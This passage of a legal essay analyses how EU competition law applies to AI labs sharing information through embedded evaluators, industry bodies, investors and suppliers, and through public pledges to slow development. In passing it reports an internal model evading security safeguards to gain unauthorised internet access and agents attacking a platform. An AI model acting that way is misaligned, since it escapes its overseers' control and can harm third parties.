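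These judgments do not prohibit an outsider from knowing the secrets of two competitors. If an evaluator studies unreleased models at two labs and passes nothing it learns from one to the other, the labs have not exchanged information. The risk under Article 101 begins when confidential, strategic information from one lab reaches the other, whether in a report, as advice or through a revealing question.

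### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator, equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". The company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but says it can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious people or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. METR therefore has access to much of the information that Anthropic would be unwise to share with a competitor such as OpenAI.

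A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will work inside OpenAI. METR has also carried out pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI gives assessors narrower access. The company says they can see some of its researchers' resources, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). METR will start with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an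 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. The restrictions are an advantage under competition law, because an assessor who never sees a launch plan cannot disclose it, and OpenAI can more easily show that it took care. Access limited to one training run can still carry risk, however, because checkpoints from the company's largest run can show how good a coming model will be.

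#### Who decides what the public sees

Embedded evaluators publish their findings, so companies need a way to keep commercial secrets out of the reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic block a report altogether, although the company did not use its veto or redact anything.

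Anthropic redacted much more freely after it gave METR deeper access. It could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help competing developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

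These redactions make it harder for readers to check METR's reasoning, but they also reduce the risk that METR will pass Anthropic's plans to competitors. Anthropic's explanation could count against it in another case, though. If the company says that certain research information would help its rivals but shares the same kind of information with one of them, it can hardly tell an authority that the information was too technical to matter.

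An evaluator's conclusion can also reveal information about a company after the company has removed the supporting evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. Competitors could use this opinion to guess how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. However, they read it at the same time as everyone else, and the models it concerned were almost four months old.

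OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI if one of its researchers carelessly mentions next month's launch, but it only covers publication, so Apollo also needs to keep such remarks out of private conversations with its other clients.

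#### A week's notice

An evaluator that covers several labs in one report has a further problem if it wants all of them to check the draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that participating companies received a draft of the public version one week before planned publication. They could not approve or reject the report, but METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

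If each company received the whole draft, each could read the findings about its competitors a week before the public. Under *Banco BPN*, even a head start that short can matter. A lab that learned that a competitor's new safeguards had failed could use the week to change its own plans, though much of the draft probably had no bearing on the next launch. METR could avoid this by sending each company only the passages about itself and publishing the full report to everyone at once.

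#### How an evaluator becomes a conduit

Suppose an evaluator working at Lab A learns that the lab's next model has failed its safety tests and needs two more months. A few days later, the evaluator tells Lab B to take its time because no other lab is close to a launch. The evaluator only wants Lab B to finish its tests properly. But Lab B knows the evaluator has been working at Lab A, and can now postpone a price cut it had planned in case Lab A launched first.

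If Lab A didn't know about the remark and had strict confidentiality terms, it would probably not be liable. Its position would be weaker if it had heard of similar remarks before and done nothing. Lab B should reject the information and keep it from the people who plan its launches, just as it should if Lab A had told it directly. The evaluator would probably escape liability for one careless remark, because it did not intend to help the labs limit competition. If the evaluator knew that both labs had come to rely on it to find out who was nearly ready to launch, its role would begin to resemble ICAP's.

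Article 101 covers only undertakings, but these can include non-profits, so an evaluator is not exempt merely because it is a charity. Anthropic uses Accenture, a commercial consultancy, as an evaluator, which suggests that there is a market for this work.

METR's own rules, which METR (2026) described in February before it had staff embedded at either company, address several of these risks. The rules set six levels of confidentiality for information. Only researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know what it can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Except in official communications, staff should not say that a particular lab has nothing close to a certain capability, or that no lab has anything close to it. Under that rule, the evaluator in the example could not have told Lab B that nobody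 else was close.

The rules also cover less obvious disclosures. A calendar entry on a meeting-room screen can reveal a project. An employee can also reveal information by confirming that METR has no access to a certain model, because a listener can then rule that model out. METR also warns staff about betting or forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. These precautions would help a lab argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen a leak.

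Codenames work less well inside a lab's own office, where everyone knows whose model the evaluators are testing. The most important precaution in that setting is to use different people at each company, or to leave enough time between assignments for their knowledge to go out of date. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods. A six-month gap would probably be enough for a test score on a model that has since gone on sale, but not for a plan to start a training run in a year's time.

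Separate teams can still influence each other through the choice of tests. METR can set its own priorities within the OpenAI training run it is studying. If its team at Anthropic found a new way for models to hide their mistakes, METR would want its OpenAI team to look for it too. It could describe a test in general terms and propose it to every lab it works with. If it proposed the test only to OpenAI, and in unusual detail, OpenAI might guess that Anthropic's next model had the problem.

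Social contacts are harder to control. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges takes this as evidence that METR isn't independent enough to hold Anthropic to account. The ties don't show that METR has revealed anything, but they matter for competition because a researcher can reveal a delay over lunch without intending to influence anyone's prices.

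Someone could also steal the information. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an access key for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A theft is not coordination between the labs, but if an evaluator had repeatedly leaked secrets, a lab that kept sending it launch plans would find it harder to claim that another leak was unforeseeable.

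### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI safety whose members have included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The announced categories do not include prices, launch dates or plans for computing power.

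A vulnerability is usually the easiest of these to share lawfully. If one member finds a prompt that bypasses the safeguards on several companies' models, the others can test it without learning when the first member will launch a product. Reports of threats, such as a criminal group trying to steal models, resemble the credit register in *Asnef-Equifax* because they describe someone outside the industry. Members would still have to leave out details that reveal how they plan to respond, such as by closing a product to new customers.

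Reports on capabilities of concern are harder to assess. A member might report that models trained in a certain way suddenly become able to plan a cyberattack from start to finish. If only that member has such a model, the report reveals the strength of its next product. The announcement lists the categories but does not specify how a member should report a result from an unreleased model, or who inside each company may read the report. Those details matter more under Article 101 than the name of the category.

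The Forum could reduce the risk by removing the reporting company's name and anything that suggests a date, and by sending the rest only to safety staff. Removing the name will not help much if members can guess it, so the Forum's staff could instead turn the report into a test for all members to run. Only the Forum's staff would then need to know which lab was concerned.

An industry body can itself be liable when its members collude. In the recycling case, the Commission fined the carmakers' association ACEA along with the companies. If the Forum's staff knew that members were using its warnings to find out when rivals would launch, and kept circulating them for that purpose, the Forum could be liable under *AC-Treuhand* despite its non-profit status. A competition policy that forbids members to discuss launches is useful evidence of the Forum's intentions if someone stops the discussion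 when a member breaks the rule.

### A minority stake in a competitor

In July 2018, the food-delivery company Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in its competitor Glovo. It increased the stake over time and took full control in July 2022. Between those dates, the two companies agreed not to hire each other's staff, exchanged commercially sensitive information, and divided up national markets in Europe. The Commission fined them a total of €329 million on 2 June 2025.

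The Commission found that Delivery Hero's stake in Glovo had made this easier. The stake put people from the two companies in contact at several levels and gave Delivery Hero access to Glovo's commercial information and influence over its decisions. The Commission said that owning a share of a competitor is not illegal in itself. Both companies settled, so no court has tested the Commission's reasoning. Since the companies had also divided up markets, the decision does not show that the exchange of information would have been unlawful on its own.

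Several companies that compete with the leading labs also own parts of them. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring. Court documents reported earlier that year showed Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages.

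The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to how much it learns about the company. According to the same court documents, Google's 14% stake in Anthropic came without voting rights, a board seat or the right to send a board observer. Microsoft had a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings until it gave up the position in July 2024. Such an observer can hear about a decision to delay a model before customers do, even though it can't block the decision. A shareholder with 5% and an observer could therefore be a more important channel for information than one with 27% that sees only the annual accounts.

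An investor needs some information to value its shares in a lab. The lab can usually provide enough by sharing past revenue, total spending and broad forecasts, without disclosing the launch date of its next model or the number of chips it will use for training. If a rival's representative sits on the lab's board, the lab can ask them to leave while it discusses products that compete with the rival's, and remove the pages about those products from their board papers. If the investor has its own AI business, people who have no part in that business should manage the shares.

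A stock-market listing would give labs another reason to be careful about what they tell investors. American securities rules generally require a listed company that tells a shareholder something important to tell the public too, unless the shareholder has agreed to keep it confidential. Competitors that hold shares would therefore receive less non-public information. But a large investor could still receive it by signing a confidentiality agreement, which does not stop the investor from using the information in its own business.

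### Suppliers that serve both sides

The cloud companies probably learn more as suppliers than as shareholders. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships with AI developers could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. Anthropic's prospectus contains a similar warning about Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Google develops its own AI models, so when its cloud business learns how many chips Anthropic wants next year, a competitor of Anthropic already has that information. This case resembles *Delivery Hero* more than *VM Remonts*, because harm can occur without anyone passing the information to another company.

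Microsoft can also pass information between competitors, since it owns part of OpenAI and sells computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic orders a large amount of capacity for March, and a Microsoft manager tells OpenAI to order soon because a competitor will need most of what is available that month. The manager may only want to sell more computing time, but OpenAI has learned when a rival expects to expand. The manager could have said only that capacity in March was limited.

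In this example, Anthropic would probably not be liable if its contract required Microsoft to keep orders secret and it had no reason to expect a leak. OpenAI would have to reject the information about its competitor, but it could still order more capacity because supplies were short. Microsoft's liability would depend on whether it intended to help the labs coordinate. A chip manufacturer that sells to every lab could also leak one lab's orders to another. DG Competition is investigating exchanges through intermediaries, according to the European Union note, so suppliers have good reason to train their sales staff as carefully as labs train their researchers.

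## Public statements about slowing down AI development

EU law is more lenient when a lab publishes its plans than when it sends them privately to competitors, because customers and investors can also use published information. But companies can still coordinate in public by making statements that are of little use to anyone except their competitors. This became a practical question for AI on 12 September 2026, when the leaders of four competing AI companies publicly supported slower development.

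### When an announcement becomes coordination

The Court of Justice's 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment concerned pulp producers that told customers their prices for the coming quarter in advance. Competitors soon learned these prices too. The Court held that the announcements did not in themselves infringe what is now Article 101 TFEU, because a producer that announced its price could not be sure what the others would do and so still faced the normal risks of competition.

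Under the Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally not a concerted practice. The Commission is more suspicious if competitors respond with their own announcements, because companies can adjust their public statements to each other until they settle on a common plan. It is also suspicious of announcements of future intentions that do not bind the company towards its customers.

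*Container Shipping* (2016) is the Commission's main case on public announcements. Fourteen shipping lines regularly announced price increases on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks ahead. Each announcement gave the amount of the increase per container, the route and the date, but not the total price. The lines could postpone or change an increase after seeing what the others had announced. Customers therefore could not rely on the figure or easily compare it with other offers, but competitors could use it to decide whether to raise their own prices.

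The lines promised to stop announcing only the amount of a price increase. For three years, any price they published had to include the main components of the total, and they could charge less than that price but not more. They also could not announce it more than 31 days before it took effect, which is roughly when customers start to book in large numbers. As in *Insurance Ireland*, the Commission made the commitments binding without finding an infringement. They still show that the Commission expects a lawful announcement to be reliable and to reach customers when they need it.

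In 2014, the Dutch competition authority accepted similar promises from the mobile operators KPN, T-Mobile and Vodafone, which agreed not to talk publicly about future prices and terms before they had finally decided on them. An executive who talks in an interview about a possible price rise doesn't help customers plan, but does let competitors respond before the company has committed itself.

More recently, the Commission has used executives' statements to investors as grounds for an investigation. In January 2024, it searched the offices of several tyre manufacturers because it suspected them of coordinating the prices of replacement tyres, partly through public communications. Michelin challenged the decision that ordered the search. The Commission's evidence consisted largely of public statements, including executives' remarks to investors on earnings calls. In July 2025, the General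 Court upheld most of the decision but annulled it for one of the periods it covered, because the Commission lacked strong enough grounds for suspicion. The court decided only whether the Commission could search, not whether the tyre makers broke the law. But AI companies should expect the Commission to read their earnings calls and press releases in the same way.

### Informing customers or inviting competitors

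A lab that announces a model for 1 October at a fixed maximum price gives its customers useful information, even though competitors will read the announcement too. A public statement that the whole industry should wait until October is much less useful to customers, because they cannot tell whether any lab will wait, but it reveals to competitors that the lab making it might be willing to.

Investors need different information from customers. They may want to know that a lab has postponed a training run, because the delay affects its costs and future sales. They have less use for a remark that the lab would wait longer if its competitors did too. As the airline study suggests, similar remarks from several competitors deserve more attention than a remark from one.

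A useful test, though not a legal one, is whether the company would have had a reason to make the statement if no competitor could hear it. A lab would still have reason to tell customers about a launch and investors about a delay, but not to tell either group how it will react to a competitor's launch.

### From July to November 2026

The idea of a joint slowdown was public before September. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated and verified pause and argued that American antitrust law might prevent it.

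In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement contains no promise about any company's models.

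On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
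2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He said the second required coordination across the industry, some of which would be legally difficult without government support.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. On outside evaluators, he promised that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day, but it does not report a specific commitment from either of them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, according to Parekh's commentary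 *AI* (2026).

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

OpenAI and Anthropic then delayed training, but gave different reasons. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would move the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed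 shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A conditional promise can help competitors coordinate even if they never speak to each other. Suppose Labs A and B each have a new model ready at the start of a twelve-week summer. While both hold back, each earns $8 million a week from its old model. A lab that launches alone earns $12 million a week. Once both have launched, they cut their prices and each earn $6 million a week.

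Lab A announces that it will wait until autumn if Lab B does, and will otherwise launch two weeks after Lab B. Over the summer, Lab B would earn $96 million by waiting (12 weeks at $8 million) and $84 million by launching immediately (2 weeks at $12 million, then 10 weeks at $6 million), so waiting is more profitable.

If Lab A needed *t* weeks to respond, Lab B would earn 12*t* + 6 × (12 − *t*) = 72 + 6*t* million dollars by launching. That exceeds $96 million only if *t* is more than four. A credible public promise to respond within four weeks is therefore enough to keep both models off the market, even though the labs have not communicated privately. The delay might also make both models safer, but the calculation is the same for labs that care only about profit.

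In his September essay, Amodei gave no date, no maximum speed and no warning of how Anthropic would respond if others went ahead. A competitor could infer that Anthropic would probably slow down more if the others did too, but not when or by how much. That is probably too imprecise to be strategic information under *Banco BPN*. Anthropic's published safety policy is more specific, since it includes a promise to match its competitors' reduction of risk under certain conditions.

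Amodei's reasons would still interest a competition authority. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", meaning that a careful company should not lose its position to a careless one. A competition lawyer could also read this as a wish to remove the commercial penalty for being slow, and that penalty is a large part of what Article 101 protects.

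The November delay has a different condition. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. A competitor cannot meet that condition by holding back its own model, which makes the promise much safer under competition law than an offer to wait for as long as OpenAI waits.

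### "We will do the same"

Of the September statements, Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators most closely resembles the acceptance of an offer. It fits the Commission's description of announcements that respond to each other, so whether it raises a competition concern depends on what he promised. Letting evaluators into an office does not fix a price or a launch date, and customers can still choose between the two companies' models. The promise would be more worrying if the companies had agreed that neither would offer better oversight than the other.

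OpenAI later gave its evaluators narrower access than Anthropic gave METR, which suggests that the companies acted independently. This is only modest evidence, since companies can agree on a principle and carry it out differently.

Altman's agreement that AI companies should "pace the frontier" concerns competition more directly, but he did not say how much slower OpenAI would go. The legal position would change if later statements added figures. Suppose one lab said it would leave eight months between major models, a second replied that six seemed reasonable, and the first then changed its figure to six. The labs would have negotiated a common pace in public, without any private contact.

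Companies may also have an innocent reason for copying each other's safety promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in that practice. If OpenAI matched Anthropic because it feared losing researchers or customers, it was competing, and EU law allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do in public. This argument works well for promises about evaluators but less well for a joint limit on speed, because companies make such a limit joint for fear of losing customers if they slow down alone.

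Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may matter more than the public promises. If the companies had privately discussed how fast to develop their models, EU law would presume that they took those discussions into account, and the statements of 12 September could be evidence of an earlier understanding. If they had discussed only how evaluators should work, the public agreement would look much less suspicious. A competition authority would therefore start with the records of the companies' meetings.

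### Announcing a delay

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November are more specific than anything the companies said in September. Parekh lists several voluntary steps, which Amodei calls experiments and not permanent commitments. Three of the steps affect how fast Anthropic does research or when it releases products.

| What Anthropic announced | What a competitor learns | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|
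| Initial training of the next model moves from November to January at the earliest | The model will probably arrive at least six weeks later than planned | Investors estimating costs and future sales |
| It will not release new frontier models generally until its filters against misuse improve | It faces less new competition from Anthropic for now | Customers deciding whether to wait or buy something else |
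| For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve later models | Anthropic's research may be slightly slower | Lawmakers considering a compulsory waiting period |

The first two items would clearly have been sensitive if Anthropic had sent them to OpenAI privately, but publishing them to everyone at once was probably lawful. Anthropic had decided on the delay, gave its own reasons and did not make the delay depend on anyone else. It had also been listed since 19 November, so investors had an obvious interest in a change to its next product.

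However, Anthropic should not have told OpenAI about its plans earlier. Altman and Brockman published their essay later the same day, and an authority might ask whether they had seen Anthropic's plans before writing it. The timing alone is weak evidence that they had, because the companies had been debating the subject for months and a short essay does not take long to write. Lotz does not report that OpenAI announced a matching delay. If OpenAI had moved its own next training run to January within hours, the explanation for the timing would matter much more.

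Anthropic also had to give something up to wait. According to ABC News, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An authority might therefore suspect that Anthropic expected its competitors to slow down as well. But a company can have its own reasons to accept this disadvantage, such as avoiding an accident or attracting cautious customers. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the extra safety work, expected other labs to follow, or reacted to something else, so the rise doesn't show whether Anthropic expected its competitors to slow down.

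Some critics think Anthropic gave up too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise lame. Under competition law, the short delay helps Anthropic, because it can wait two weeks without losing much even if nobody else does. A company that stopped releasing models for two years would find it harder to explain why this made sense without an understanding with its competitors.

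### Asking governments to act

The July statement is the easiest to defend because its signatories asked a government to develop tools for slowing AI development. Competitors may take a common position on legislation, as the carmakers did on emissions, provided they do not use that position to coordinate their own conduct.

A personal comment published with the July statement comes closer to that limit. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Labs could lawfully design a way to verify a training limit, since this resembles developing a technical standard. They would need to be much more careful about choosing the training limit or starting to follow it together.

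Signing a statement in a personal capacity gives the signatory's company only limited protection, because an authority may doubt that a chief executive's views on the company's main product are purely private. It could more easily accept that a researcher with no influence over launches was speaking personally. The signatory's capacity would matter only if the statement revealed a company's plans, which the July statement does not.

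In his September essay, Amodei publicly asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver and proposed that competing companies agree on limits. His November essay relies more on legislation, proposing compulsory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can improve the next one, and thresholds that block models without adequate safeguards. Parekh notes that Amodei's proposed legal waiting period is 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14. Companies would not infringe Article 101 by observing such a period if the EU made it compulsory, but they could not rely on the proposed law as a defence if they privately agreed to observe the period while lawmakers were still debating it.

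Some of what Amodei asked for in September was already law in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he did not mention Europe, although the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. Labs do not need a joint promise to do these things, and a public statement that they will obey the Act reveals almost nothing about their strategy. However, the Act does not set a common limit on the pace of development, so it does not protect labs under competition law if they agree on one.

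### A lawsuit in California

Four subscribers to AI services were the first to argue in court that the September statements were unlawful coordination. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September 2026, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The case is at an early stage, and no ruling on its merits is publicly known.

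Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance, because the American law they are suing under requires some kind of agreement. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

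A concerted practice is enough under EU law, so an authority would not need to find an offer and an acceptance. It would ask whether the companies' statements revealed their future conduct precisely enough to help them coordinate. It would also have to explain why these were not ordinary public announcements, which EU law generally allows. The request for a waiver would matter less, because a company can infringe Article 101 without knowing its conduct is unlawful, and can ask for legal certainty about conduct that turns out to be lawful.

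An EU case about a common slowdown would probably fail if it relied only on the public statements, because the replies did not reveal how any company would change its pace. Evidence of private discussions about training or launches could make the case much stronger. European subscribers seeking damages would also have to show what the slowdown cost them, which would be difficult if new models kept arriving at the usual rate.

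### Von der Leyen and Ribera

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, soon after Amodei's essay, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced models and pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also promised to convene the labs.

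A meeting called by the Commission would be safer than a private one if officials set the agenda, lawyers attended and companies gave their individual plans only to the Commission. But Article 101 would still apply to what the companies told each other, as it does in the AI Office's taskforce.

Two weeks after the speech, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". A competition authority could easily prove that the signatories had agreed to something, which it could not easily do for the statements of 12 September. But a company's promise to audit itself does not necessarily restrict competition,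 and on Basu's reading the accord did not commit the companies to slowing down.

If the Law360 headline is right, Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, took a different view in her New York speech and said that competition between AI companies reduces risk. There is a reasonable case for this, since customers can leave a supplier whose models behave badly and competitors have a reason to look for each other's flaws. But customers may not notice a danger that mainly affects other people, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and a company that spends months reducing that danger may lose sales.

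The two positions are compatible if governments set the pace and companies keep competing within it, but they conflict if the Commission wants labs to agree among themselves to slow down. Neither speech addresses what a lab may say to a competitor, and neither binds a court. If the Commission's competition department proposed a fine for such an agreement, von der Leyen and Ribera would both take part in the decision, because the commissioners adopt these decisions together.

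## Whether a safety purpose changes the legal answer

A lab accused of sharing its plans with a competitor would almost certainly answer that it did so for safety. It could make this argument in four ways, some stronger than others: in the assessment of the object of the exchange, under an exception for rules in the public interest, as evidence that the exchange was part of some other lawful cooperation, or under Article 101(3).

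### Ten Irish beef processors

In 1998, a study for the Irish government and the beef industry concluded that Ireland had too many slaughterhouses, and that the number of processors should fall from 20 to between four and six. A ministerial task force reached similar conclusions a year later. The ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, then planned to cut capacity by about a quarter. Those that stayed in business would pay the others to close, through a levy of €2 for each animal they slaughtered, or €11 for each one above their usual number.

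In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the beef processors said their plan was meant to make a struggling industry more efficient. The Court of Justice held that this aim did not matter when deciding whether the plan had a restrictive object, because an agreement can have such an object even if it "also pursues other legitimate objectives". The processors could rely on those objectives only under what is now Article 101(3).

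The task force's support did not change the Court's conclusion, and neither did the plan's time limits. Processors that closed had to stay out of the Irish market for only two years, but the Court said such limits could matter only under the exemption, if at all. Labs that jointly held back their models for six months could expect the Court to treat that time limit the same way.

The case concerned an agreement to reduce capacity, and the processors pointed out that their plan involved no exchange of information. But the rule about good intentions is general, and the Court has repeated it in later cases on other kinds of coordination.

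### When context helps

In April 2020, while the football season was suspended because of Covid, clubs in Portugal's top two divisions agreed not to hire players who had ended their contracts because of the pandemic. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the Court called this a manifest restriction of competition for players and held that a pandemic does not in itself justify an exception to Article 101. However, the Portuguese court had to consider the pandemic and the clubs' aims before deciding whether the agreement was a restriction by object.

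The clubs made the unusual argument that a league works only if its teams stay reasonably stable during a season, because otherwise a rich club can buy its opponents' players halfway through. The agreement therefore protected competition on the pitch, even though it restricted competition for players. The Court distinguished this aim from objectives that are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint".

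Most AI safety objectives are probably neutral in this sense. Preventing a biological attack is legitimate, but it doesn't make labs compete harder. A lab could argue that a catastrophe would destroy public trust and shrink the market for everyone. A judge might find this too remote, since the Irish processors could also say they were saving their industry. A lab would do better to show that the exchange helped competition, using the kind of specific evidence *HSBC* requires.

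Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, because a company with poor standards can lose customers and damage its reputation. Competition on responsible development makes it easier to argue that better safety benefits customers, but it also makes exchanging information about future safeguards legally riskier, as in *Car Emissions*.

For arrangements that resemble a classic cartel, such as dividing up markets, the Court allows an authority to limit its examination of the context to what is strictly necessary. Other conduct needs a fuller examination. Labs that exchanged test results would have a better claim to the fuller examination than labs that jointly postponed their launches, because a joint delay looks more like limiting output.

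The Court's press release, *The no-poach of players agreement concluded by Portuguese football clubs* (2026), says in its headline that the agreement can potentially be compatible with EU law. Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) warns against reading too much into the headline. The Court left the decision to the Portuguese judges, who must give specific reasons if they find the agreement was not a restriction by object.

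### The public-interest exception

Some restrictions fall outside Article 101(1) because they serve the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court accepted that the Dutch bar could protect lawyers' independence by forbidding them from going into partnership with accountants. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), it applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules. A firm that can rely on this exception does not have to prove the economic benefits that Article 101(3) requires.

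Since December 2023 it has been clear that the exception does not cover restrictions by object, although it otherwise looks well suited to AI safety. The Court said so in *European Superleague Company* (2023), about FIFA's and UEFA's power to block rival football competitions, and on the same day in a case about the International Skating Union. It considers the harm from such restrictions too great for a public-interest objective to justify them. According to Chillin'Competition's *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)* (2024), this limit was among the issues that commentators on the judgments raised most often. If an authority showed that two labs' exchange of launch dates was a restriction by object, the labs could not use the exception, however dangerous their models were.

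The exception remains available for restrictions by effect. *Rogon* (2026), about the German football federation's rules on players' agents, shows how it might apply to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The federation's rules could qualify for the exception even though they affected agents, who were not its members. The Court also held that rules with different objectives or effects may need separate assessment. If the Forum required members to report new attacks on their models and to announce launches in advance, a court could accept the first rule and reject the second.

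The Forum would have to prove that its rule was suitable for protecting the public, that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and that the harm to competition was not excessive. It might also have to explain why a court should treat it like a bar association or a sports federation. *Tondela* extends the exception to any form of coordination between an association and its members, so the Forum would not need a formal rulebook. But the Court also distinguished the clubs' agreement from rules that a sports body makes as part of a mission recognised by public authorities. An association of large AI developers has no such mission, and two labs talking outside an association would have an even weaker claim.

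### Exchanges needed for lawful cooperation

Labs may also share sensitive information if lawful cooperation would not work without it. Lawyers call such an exchange an ancillary restraint. According to the European Union note, it must be objectively necessary for the cooperation and proportionate to its aims. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court held that a restriction is not objectively necessary merely because the main activity would be harder or less profitable without it.

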